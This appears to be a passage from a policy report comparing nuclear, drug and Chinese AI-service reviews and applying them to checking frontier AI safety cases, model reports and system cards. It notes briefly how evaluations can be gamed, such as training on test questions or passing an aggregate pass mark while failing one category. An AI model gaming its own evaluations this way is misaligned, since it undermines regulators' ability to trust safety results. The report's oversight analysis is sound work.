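Later assessments have not been much quicker. ONR expected its assessment of Rolls-Royce's small modular reactor to take 57 months and finish in December 2026. (NucNet gave August 2026, but December fits ONR's plan of 29 months for the final step, which began in August 2024.) A company can stop after two steps if it only wants to know whether the design has a fundamental flaw. One such assessment took just under two years, compared with up to five for a full one (Atkin, 2025, *World first as GE Vernova completes Step 2 Generic Design Assessment*).

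In September 2026, the government ordered a further assessment, this time of the Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor (World Nuclear News, *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment*, 2026). Its designer, X-energy (2026), expects the assessment to take about three years and hopes to save work by reusing documents that the US nuclear regulator has reviewed. ONR allows this but must still reach its own conclusion, and British law, unlike that of many other countries, requires the company to show that it has reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable. ONR considers late or poor documents from the company the biggest threat to completing an assessment.

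### New medicines in the United States: reviewing data

A drug company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States sends the FDA an application containing its trial results. Before judging whether the drug works, the FDA has 60 days under federal regulations (eCFR) to decide whether the application is complete enough for a substantive review.

If the application is not complete enough, the FDA can refuse to file it. A refusal is not a judgment of the drug itself. The FDA reports that it refused more than 200 applications over ten years. When the drug had an active ingredient that was new to the agency, the company took an average of 426 days to resubmit. A careless application can therefore delay a company by more than a year, while the FDA spends at most 60 days on it.

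The FDA has published the checklists its staff use for this decision, but warns that they may not cover everything and that the agency alone decides. *MAPP 6025.4*, an FDA policy manual for staff, focuses on applications whose gaps are less obvious than a missing section.

Reviewers may also notice problems that do not justify a refusal but could still threaten approval. FDA's *MAPP 6010.5* (2018) calls these "filing review issues". Under an earlier version of the FDA's policy, staff had to tell the company about any such issues, or confirm that they had found none, within 14 days after the 60-day mark. The company would then know the reviewers' first concerns by about day 74 and could start preparing its answers.

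In the full review, the FDA works from data on individual patients as well as the company's summary tables. Its statisticians can rerun the company's analysis, try a different method, or check whether the result depends on which patients the company left out. A reviewer with data on individual participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could likewise calculate every result, including those the developer had not emphasised.

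Reanalysis cannot expose invented figures if they are consistent with each other. FDA inspectors therefore visit some of the sites that ran the trials and compare the submitted data with the original patient records. The FDA can refuse approval if the company does not give officials an adequate opportunity to inspect its facilities, controls and relevant records (eCFR).

Under the regulations, a 180-day review period starts when the FDA files the application. In practice, the agency works to targets it has negotiated with the industry under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which lets it charge companies for reviews. The current target for a drug with a new active ingredient is ten months from filing, or six months for a priority application. FDA's *Guidance for Review Staff and Industry* explains how staff should manage the first review cycle. If an application fails, the company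 can resubmit it for another cycle.

The FDA's review deadline puts pressure on the agency, but the drug stays off the market if the agency misses it. When the US testing window for an AI model closes, by contrast, the developer is free to release the model.

### AI services in China: reviewing against a pass mark

China requires providers of generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a filing before public launch. Providers file through their local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This filing is separate from an older requirement to file the service's algorithm with the central office, so a generative AI product needs both filings (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*).

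The provider assesses its own service first. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, explains how and sets numerical pass marks.

| What the provider tests | Minimum test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
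| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |

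Only the 90% pass mark is in the main text of the standard. The other pass marks and all the sample sizes come from an annex included "for reference". The whole standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but it was written to support filing and official testing, so a provider has a good reason to follow it.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of what it calls socialist core values, such as inciting people to overthrow the state, promoting terrorism or spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine concern discrimination, and most of the rest concern commercial violations and the rights of other people. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as those providing medical information. The list doesn't mention biological weapons, hacking or loss of control over a model, although an official could probably interpret a few of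 the risks, such as endangering national security, broadly enough to cover some dangerous answers.

The limit on refusals stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse to talk about anything sensitive. The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender and health.

The standard is weaker on who writes the questions, because providers build their own question banks. It suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing the model again, but its rules for these banks do not require providers to keep training questions separate from the ones they report results for. Providers must update the banks at least once a month, which helps only if the new questions differ from the old ones.

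Outside testing can correct for this. The standard is also meant as a reference for government departments and third-party testers, so officials can apply the same pass marks with questions the provider has not seen. Several companies that must meet the standard, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft it. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

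China's filing system handles far more submissions than ONR. Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, reports that 64 services had completed the filing by December 2023 and 302 a year later. Another 446, more than one a day, completed it in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). ONR completed four reactor assessments between 2007 and 2022.

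Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* reports that 796 generative AI services had completed filing in China by 28 February 2026. A further 481 applications had completed a simpler registration, which local offices handle for products that use a model already on file. Live products must display the model's name and their filing or registration number. The totals count only services that passed, so they do not show how hard it is to pass.

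### What each method catches and misses

Suppose a developer submitted Hong and colleagues' trial as proof that its model gives novices no material help with biological weapons. A reviewer using ONR's method would try to trace that claim to its evidence and find that too few participants succeeded for the trial to support it. A reviewer using the FDA's method would find the same weakness in the participants' records, and would also see whether the developer had dropped anyone from the analysis or reported only the more reassuring measure. If the regulator had only set a pass mark, such as a success rate no higher than the internet group's, the model would have passed.

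ONR's method is the best of these at finding a gap in the reasoning, such as a danger the company never considered. But inspectors can miss a mistake in a document they did not sample, and they depend on the company's figures unless they commission their own analysis. Two inspection teams might also disagree about whether the same case is good enough.

The FDA's method is the most likely to expose selective reporting and invented data. But even a perfect analysis of a trial can't reveal what the trial did not measure. A side effect that affects one patient in 50,000 will probably not appear among a few thousand participants, and a reviewer can learn little from a trial of novices about what an expert could do with the same model.

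A pass mark is quick to apply and treats every company alike, but a model can pass overall while failing badly in one category. Under the Chinese standard, a bank of 2,000 questions might include the minimum of 50 on promoting terrorism, and about 25 of those would appear in a sample of 1,000. A model that failed all 25 and nothing else would score about 97.5%, well above the 90% pass mark. A regulator could fix this by setting a separate pass mark for each category, but it would still have to think of every category in advance.

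### What could carry over to frontier models

ONR will not assess a safety system separately from the reactor around it because, it says, it cannot approve equipment that companies may use in a range of applications. A frontier model raises a similar problem, since customers connect it to tools and use it in ways that the developer never tested. The FDA avoids much of this problem because it approves a drug for stated uses, even though doctors may prescribe it for others.

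ONR has a partial solution for reactors that do not yet have a site. The company describes a "generic site envelope", a set of conditions such as earthquake risk and local population that should cover most possible sites. ONR accepts the design within those limits, and a later operator has to show that its site fits them. An AI developer could similarly define who may use the model and with which tools and safeguards, and return to the regulator before going outside those limits. This would work for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but not once the developer had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because users could then remove the safeguards.

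The lack of settled tests is a bigger obstacle for the FDA's method and for pass marks than for ONR's method. The first two depend on a test that measures something relevant, whereas ONR assesses an argument, in which a company can combine several imperfect kinds of evidence and state what is missing. But ONR's inspectors have long-established principles and detailed technical guides, and an AI regulator would start with much less.

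Even ONR does not quantify every risk. It treats the threat from a thief or saboteur differently from the risk of an accident, because an intelligent adversary plans ahead in ways that a probability cannot capture. The same objection applies to Clymer and colleagues' estimate of misuse risk, which they based on a red team's success rate. Their model may still be useful for identifying which assumptions matter most, but a regulator following ONR's practice would not base its decision on the final figure.

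China's limits on both too few and too many refusals could transfer fairly directly, as a quick check that a model's safeguards still work after an update. The 95% pass mark would be far too low for dangerous requests. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, a user would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts.

Time is the hardest constraint. The FDA's completeness check alone can take twice as long as the whole US testing window for AI models, and ONR plans 48 months for a full assessment. A frontier model would be obsolete long before such a long review ended.

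A regulator could save time by following ONR's order of work and examining a developer's methods, planned tests and criteria for acceptable risk while the model is still in training. Only the final results would then need checking before release. The EU's Code of Practice partly follows this order, since a developer submits its safety framework before its first Model Report, but only about a week before. The developer would also need to freeze the model and its safeguards before the final tests, which may be hard because late changes are common in software.

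The completeness check would be the easiest part of the FDA's review to copy, because it does not require a settled science of testing. Officials could see within a few days whether a Model Report lacked any required parts. But the FDA's check works because an incomplete application delays the product, whereas an incomplete Model Report does not delay the model's release.

Staffing would limit a regulator even if it had the power to delay a release. ONR put more than 40 specialists on a single reactor design. If the AI Office had the 160 staff that the think tank Pour Demain recommends, and they all worked only on reviewing submissions, it could assign teams of that size to about four models at a time.

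## How good are the safety documents developers have written?

A reviewer needs some idea of what a good submission contains before judging one. Suppose again that a developer claims its model gives novices no material help with biological weapons. The reviewer can ask six questions about the document:

- Which version of the model does the claim cover, with which safeguards, for which users and for how long?
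- How much extra help would count as material, and did the developer decide this before it saw the results?
- Would the evidence have looked different if the claim were false?
- How did the developer run each test, and how hard did it try to bring out the model's abilities?
- What are the best objections, and how does the developer answer them?
- What doubt remains, and what new finding would change the conclusion?

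Outsiders rarely see what developers send to regulators, so researchers have mostly assessed the documents that developers publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the non-profit SaferAI, scores the commitments companies make in their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces what happened to such commitments when developers revised their frameworks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares system cards with a reporting standard. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' safety practices as a whole.

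| Study | Sample | Scoring method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | 12 frameworks | 65 weighted criteria, from 0 to 100% | Median 18%; highest 34% (Anthropic), lowest 8% (Cohere) |
| Zhu | 12 pairs of successive framework versions | 710 commitments traced from one version to the next | 64% of material changes not clearly announced |
| Reed and colleagues | 3 system cards from spring 2025 | Criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests | 16 of 23 criteria at least partly met by one or more cards; 7 met by none |
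| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies | 100 indicators of disclosure | Average 41 out of 100; IBM 95, xAI and Midjourney 14 |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies | 37 indicators; letter grades from seven experts | C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral |

### What the frameworks promise

The SaferAI team adapted its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and calls them aspirational. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing developers with each other, and a score of 18% doesn't mean that a framework does 18% of what is needed. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

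The frameworks were particularly weak on thresholds. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Vague criteria also weaken the EU's Model Reports, which measure a model against its developer's own framework. Most companies also scored close to zero on plans to look for dangers nobody has listed yet.

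*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores whether a commitment is present, not its quality. A developer could score well for a clear threshold set far too high. It could also break its promise, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for a policy it replaced in February 2026.

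The scores also leave out companies that published nothing. Sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish a framework, and four joined them later. Only 12 had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an overview by the AI testing organisation METR.

Developers can also change a framework after a regulator or customer has relied on it. Zhu found that for 64% of material changes, the developer's own account of the revision did not tell readers that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if naming the general type of commitment counts as disclosure. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold partly by a doubling of the rate of AI progress in 2020–2024. It replaced this with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates", while its announcement said it had sharpened its capability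 levels.

Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. Developers did not announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The three-quarters figure excludes 173 new commitments that Zhu also counted. If they count as improvements, slightly less than half of all the changes were for the worse.

The AI Office can spot unannounced changes more easily than the public can, because the Code's signatories send it every updated framework and it can compare the versions. Zhu's proposal would save it that work by requiring developers to list each material change and its direction.

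### What the system cards leave out

Reed and colleagues assessed three of the most detailed system cards of their time, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting a model's results on chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A report gets full, half or no credit on each criterion.

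The Gemini card's benchmarks each earned some credit on at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, while the Claude card's best benchmark earned some credit on 11 of 23. None of the three cards gave a sample question, a full account of how testers brought out the model's abilities, or a specific result that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

The format of a test can change what a reader concludes from the results. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model solves problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but a reader of its system card could still have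 thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the others, though the experts had answered a harder version of one test. The original comparison showed that Gemini was improving, but not that it already matched experts.

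All three cards came out before STREAM, and Reed and colleagues believe reporting has become more detailed over time. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for some of what the cards lacked, including sample outputs and an account of how signatories ran each test. Model Reports may therefore be better than these system cards, but only the AI Office can judge whether they are.

Poor reporting extends beyond biology. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes systematic gaps in the published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is, because a model that has seen the questions may appear to know more about viruses than it does, or to be better at refusing dangerous requests.

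The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had rewritten the indicators and added new companies, so growing secrecy may not explain the whole fall. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computation and energy it used for training, but did not do so in 2025.

### Why a good score doesn't make a sound argument

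A company can disclose a great deal without showing that its model is safe. IBM's score of 95 includes credit for information on topics such as training data and energy use, and IBM is not among the 12 companies with a published frontier safety framework. Hong and colleagues reported their laboratory trial openly, but it still can't show that AI gives novices no material help.

The Future of Life Institute comes closer to judging quality, since its experts read the evidence and decide how much weight each indicator deserves. But they grade companies rather than safety arguments, and the indicators include military work, whistleblower protection and whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. Neither Z.ai nor Alibaba Cloud had published a safety framework, yet each received a D- for safety frameworks, largely because of the Chinese rules they operate under.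 The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

Scorers often disagree, even when they have written criteria. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. They settled the rest by discussion. The SaferAI team revised its scores until little disagreement remained, and Reed and colleagues used group meetings and, in a few cases, a majority vote. The Future of Life Institute averages its experts' grades and keeps the individual grades confidential. None of these methods measures how often a different team would have reached a different result.

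Zhu measured agreement more thoroughly, but every check used versions of Anthropic's Claude, and no other person coded the documents independently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, two other Claude models agreed with Zhu's codes at 0.94 or better on whether a change was material. Agreement was only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The exact rate of unannounced change is therefore uncertain, but the broad finding is more reliable than the agreement score suggests, because the two models' rates were only a few points lower than Zhu's on the same sample.

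A company's score can depend as much on the criteria as on who applies them. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which used a broader set of indicators, gave them 5% and 20%. A regulator that set a pass mark based on such scores would struggle to defend its decisions about companies near that mark.

None of these studies traces a developer's argument from its main claim to the evidence for it. Outside reviewers have done something similar for a few of Anthropic's risk reports, but the best-documented failure of a safety case comes from military aviation.

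### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over southern Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent review for the government, published in 2009 as *The Nimrod Review*. He concluded that escaped fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. The duct ran through a part of the aircraft where fuel could collect, and Nimrods had been flying with this weakness for decades.

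The Nimrod already had a safety case, written between 2001 and 2005, which should have identified the danger. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, which were meant to identify and assess the aircraft's hazards. A Ministry of Defence project team completed the work, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and for many of them it recommended only further work. The unresolved hazards included the fire hazard from the hot air duct. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems still gave its customer the impression that the task was complete. The project team accepted the work and later rated the fire hazard "tolerable" without adequate grounds. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading BAE Systems' reports.

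According to Haddon-Cave, those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case became a record of what they thought they already knew, so an open hazard looked like unfinished paperwork rather than a possible cause of death. The Ministry's project team had a relatively junior person manage the task, and the independent adviser saw little need to study the details.

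Thirty years of flying was only weak evidence about this hazard. A fire needed fuel to leak in a particular place and reach a hot enough surface, and decades could easily pass without both happening. The failure of a hot air duct on another Nimrod in 2004 had also been a warning. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that a new model is safe because its predecessors have not caused a catastrophe.

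A reviewer with no knowledge of aircraft fuel systems could have found the main problem by counting the hazards still open in the documents. The people who approved the documents did not act on that information.

### Does arguing for safety hide the danger?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the task encourages such failures. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people told to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to interpret unclear evidence as favourable, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead, by starting from possible accidents and working back to their causes.

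This could happen without dishonesty. An analyst arguing for safety would probably start with the reassuring overall figure in Hong and colleagues' results, while one looking for danger would start with the intermediate steps, where the group with AI mostly did better.

Some AI researchers share her concern. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* discusses a criticism by Greenblatt, who thinks writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning and that they should focus on collecting evidence instead.

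Defenders of safety cases have suggested several remedies. One is to have someone argue that the system is unsafe. *Safety Cases* briefly proposes that a regulator review a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case. Haddon-Cave had earlier recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to keep writers' attention on danger. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. A new name would probably have achieved little, but that isn't a strong reason against having a second team look for evidence of danger.

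Another remedy is to search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. In eliminative argumentation, authors list every defeater they can think of and then try to rule out each one. This makes bad news harder to ignore, although authors may still choose objections they can easily answer. The list is useful only if a serious defeater can prevent acceptance. Nimrod's open hazards were in effect a list of unanswered objections, and they made no difference because the customer accepted the work anyway.

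Regulators can also require that an independent adviser challenge the safety case, but this achieves nothing if the adviser doesn't read the reports, as QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod safety case shows.

An easier precaution is for developers to write down before testing which results would change their conclusion. This would make it harder to explain away a bad result. None of the three system cards that Reed and colleagues examined stated such conditions.

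Leveson's objection is plausible, but the Nimrod case doesn't prove it. BAE Systems' engineers were supposed to look for hazards, much as she recommends, and they did it badly because they thought the aircraft was safe. A different document format might not have changed that belief. Her objection still gives a regulator good reason to distrust a submission with no unfavourable evidence.

### Have AI safety cases lost touch with safety engineering?

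Feakins, Habli and Morgan, researchers at the University of York, accept that safety cases could work for AI but argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have misunderstood the method. Their main complaint is that much of the AI literature treats a safety case as a justification that the developer writes once the model is ready for release. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until the system goes out of use.

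An AI developer that starts its safety case after training can argue only that it tested the finished model and found no serious problem. By then it may have missed the chance to remove dangerous material from the training data, or to choose a design whose reasoning is easier to monitor. Aircraft engineers, by comparison, judge safety by the design decisions that made a crash less likely as well as by test results.

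Feakins and colleagues give a simple example of the alternative. The developer first considers whether it can remove information about biological weapons from the training data. Because it can't remove everything, it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training is imperfect too, so the developer adds further safeguards. It then records the remaining risk and names who is responsible for accepting it. A reviewer can see what the developer tried at each stage and ask why it did not do more.

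They also identify technical faults. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, one claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Researchers have also proposed separate safety cases for different stages, such as early training, but separating them could hide how a decision at one stage creates a problem at another.

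The York researchers also question how AI safety cases define harm. *Safety Cases* concentrates on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The fault behind such a catastrophe might first cause much smaller harms, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions. If the safety case covers only catastrophes, the developer could leave out these early signs of the fault. But a document that tried to cover every harm from a general-purpose model might never be finished, so a regulator has to decide which harms to include.

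*Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes a persuasive criticism of timing that also applies to the EU's Model Report, which developers need not submit before the day of release, when major changes to the model are expensive. The paper's proposed replacement is less well tested. Its sample safety case is an illustration based on published research, not a full case for a real model. The authors also expect that many numerical methods from safety engineering will be difficult to apply to systems as uncertain as frontier models.

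### How sure should the developer be?

A developer that writes "the model is safe enough" could be almost certain of the claim or think it only slightly more likely than not, and a reviewer needs to know which. The simplest way to show this is to mark each sub-claim as strong, weak or untested and explain why. A developer that uses eliminative argumentation can also report how many objections it has ruled out. But ruling out eight of ten objections does not make the claim 80% likely to be true, because the other two might be the most serious.

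Some methods assign a probability to each sub-claim, then calculate the probability that the whole argument holds. Suppose experts are 90% sure of each of the five sub-claims in the biological weapons example. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

These doubts are unlikely to be independent, however. If the testers failed to draw out what the model can do, the trial's result and the forecast based on it are probably both misleading. The table shows how much the answer depends on whether the doubts overlap.

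| Confidence in each of five sub-claims | All true, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 95% | 77% | 75% | 95% |
| 90% | 59% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 33% | 0% | 80% |

Multiplying probabilities can also make a developer seem more confident than it should be. Suppose it has two arguments that its model is safe, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the arguments are independent, the chance that both fail is only 1%. But if both rely on the same red team, and there is a 5% chance that the team was not good enough to support either argument, the chance that both fail is at least 5%.

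The overall probability also depends on how the author divides up the argument. Splitting one sub-claim into three and giving each a 90% chance lowers it, although the evidence hasn't changed. Leaving out an awkward sub-claim raises it, and the calculation excludes any danger that nobody has thought of.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2017) showed that methods of this kind could produce implausible results. They also found that the methods' supporters had usually offered an illustrative example rather than a proper test. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in an argument about cyber misuse in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They found it difficult to produce reliable numbers, but the attempt helped them improve the safety case. This suggests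 that developers can reasonably use such estimates to find the weakest parts of their arguments, without asking regulators to trust the final figure.

The chance that a safety argument is wrong can also matter much more than the risk calculated within it, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) explained in *Probing the Improbable*, on estimating the risk of very unlikely disasters. Suppose a developer calculates that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in ten million, the example threshold that Buhl and colleagues give, and is 99% sure that its argument is right. Suppose also that if the argument is wrong, the chance is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, or 100 times the threshold, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. Better calculations within the argument would hardly change that figure. The developer would have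 to find out whether its main assumptions are true, or add a safeguard that would still work if they were false.

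## What happens when submissions are too long or too many?

A regulator may learn little from even a sound safety argument if nobody has time to check the evidence behind it. Offshore operators in Britain have submitted safety cases of up to 1,000 pages. AI developers' documents are shorter, but they arrive much more often.

Anthropic's system cards give an idea of how long submissions could be, because an EU Model Report has to cover many of the same topics. The cards are public documents rather than submissions, though, and are among the longest of their kind.

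| System card | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 317 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 212 |

The first three page counts are second-hand: they come from *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025), *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (ypyl, 2026) and *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (All Things How). The last two are the final page numbers in Anthropic's documents. The cards doubled in length in seven months and then shrank by a third.

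Between February and 1 September 2026, Anthropic issued at least seven system cards, or about one a month. Three came out within five weeks: Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in early June, and Sonnet 5 on 30 June. Developers also revise cards after release, so reviewers have to keep track of versions as well as new cards. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 lists changes on 24 and 25 November, including a correction about which data the company had used to train for one benchmark.

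Other developers write less than Anthropic. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's card stingy compared with Anthropic's "giant doorstops".

### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose ten developers each file four 250-page reports a year. The regulator receives 10,000 pages, and at 10 pages an hour its staff can read everything in 1,000 hours, which is less than one person's working year.

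Checking takes far longer. Suppose reviewers pick 45 claims from each report, which gives them a 90% chance of catching at least one fault if one claim in 20 is faulty. For each claim, they have to find the evidence, request the underlying records and check whether those records support the developer's wording. At eight hours per claim, this takes 14,400 hours a year, or nine full-time reviewers working 1,600 hours each. All these figures are assumptions, and the table shows what happens when one of them changes.

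| Change | Reading (hours) | Checking (hours) | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 14,400 | 9.6 |
| Reports are twice as long | 2,000 | 14,400 | 10.3 |
| Each developer files 12 reports a year | 3,000 | 43,200 | 28.9 |
| Reviewers trace 15 claims per report | 1,000 | 4,800 | 3.6 |
| Each claim takes 2 hours | 1,000 | 3,600 | 2.9 |
| Each claim takes 40 hours | 1,000 | 72,000 | 45.6 |

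Doubling the length of every report adds less than one reviewer to the staff a regulator needs. Reading takes more work than tracing claims only if the regulator traces three or fewer per report. The number of reports and the effort per claim affect staffing much more than length does. Comparing a figure with a log might take two hours, while repeating an automated test might take a week.

Length also slows checking. If badly organised reports add one hour to the search for each claim's evidence, the regulator spends an extra 1,800 hours a year, more than it needs to read all 10,000 pages.

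Annual averages also understate the workload in busy periods. One report takes 385 hours to read and check, and a reviewer has about 110 working hours in three weeks. If three reports arrive together and the regulator wants answers within three weeks, it needs all ten reviewers working on them. Between them, the ten would also have to understand virology, hacking and machine learning, and few people could switch easily between those subjects.

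### How true information can weaken oversight

A regulator that can't keep up with the information it receives is vulnerable to what Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls "information capture". *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) defines this as the excessive use of information to gain control over a regulator's decisions. The older idea of regulatory capture involves companies winning over officials with favours or the promise of jobs, but information capture can succeed even when officials are determined to resist it. It requires no false statement and can also happen by accident.

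Wagner traces excessive submissions to what she calls filter failure. Appeal courts limit the length of briefs, so lawyers have to decide what matters before a judge reads anything. US agencies writing environmental rules have no such limits, and the law requires them to consider everything they receive. Companies have reason to send too much, because leaving something out may weaken their position in a later lawsuit and the work of reading falls on others. Public interest groups then run out of time and money to follow the technical detail, and drop out. The agency loses the opponents who would have told it which parts of a company's material were wrong or irrelevant.

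A safety submission could have this effect without anyone intending it. A developer with results like Hong and colleagues' might put the finding of no significant difference on page 20, the wide confidence interval on page 140 and the age of the tested models in an appendix. Although the developer has disclosed everything, a reviewer short of time may read the finding and miss its limitations.

Wagner's evidence comes from US pollution rules, so it does not establish that information capture occurs with AI submissions. The AI Office can choose its own questions and would not have to answer every point in a Model Report. But it is worse off than the agencies she studied in another respect, because outside groups can't review an unpublished report at all, and the office has to find the weak points alone.

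Public system cards have outside readers, but even they skip parts. One blogger who reviews each new card wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the June card was 319 pages long and that he had skipped some of it. He also skimmed whatever had changed little since earlier cards. That is a sensible way to save time, but it would miss a passage that should have changed and did not.

### NuScale's 12,000 pages

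Submissions in the nuclear industry can be very large. At the end of 2016, the American company NuScale Power applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for approval of a small modular reactor. According to NuScale Power (2020), the application had more than 12,000 pages. The company also submitted 14 reports on particular topics and gave the NRC's auditors more than two million pages of supporting information. It spent over $500 million and two million hours of labour developing the information it needed to apply.

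NuScale says the first of the review's six phases took 115,000 hours, or nearly ten hours for each page of the application. At that rate, the 10,000 pages in the AI example would need 60 reviewers instead of ten. The NRC's staff still could not have read everything in that time, because reading two million pages at 10 pages an hour would take 200,000 hours.

The NRC finished the review in August 2020, within its planned 42 months. Its *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) identifies two main problems with the content of the review, one of which was missing information. When NuScale applied, it had not completed the required piping design, and tests of an important valve in the emergency cooling system were not available. Those tests later led to numerous design changes, which the staff had to review while the rest of the work continued. The NRC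 tracked 29 "highly challenging issues", some caused by an incomplete design or missing evidence.

The other problem was that some reviewers spent more time on a topic than its risk justified. The NRC had divided the application among specialist branches, and reviewers did not always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole reactor. The staff and the company were also still trying to agree on which risks mattered most during the detailed review.

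The nuclear industry blames the regulator for much of the volume. *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade body, argues that NRC staff ask for more detail than they need to reach a decision. It reports that the cost of reviewing a design has more than quadrupled since the late 1990s, after adjusting for inflation. Its table supports a slightly smaller rise, from $24 million for the cheapest review to $95 million for the most expensive, which was still unfinished. NuScale expected to pay fees of $55–65 million, compared with the NRC's original forecast of $40 million. A NuScale executive contributed significantly to the report, so it is a partisan account, but the figures are public.

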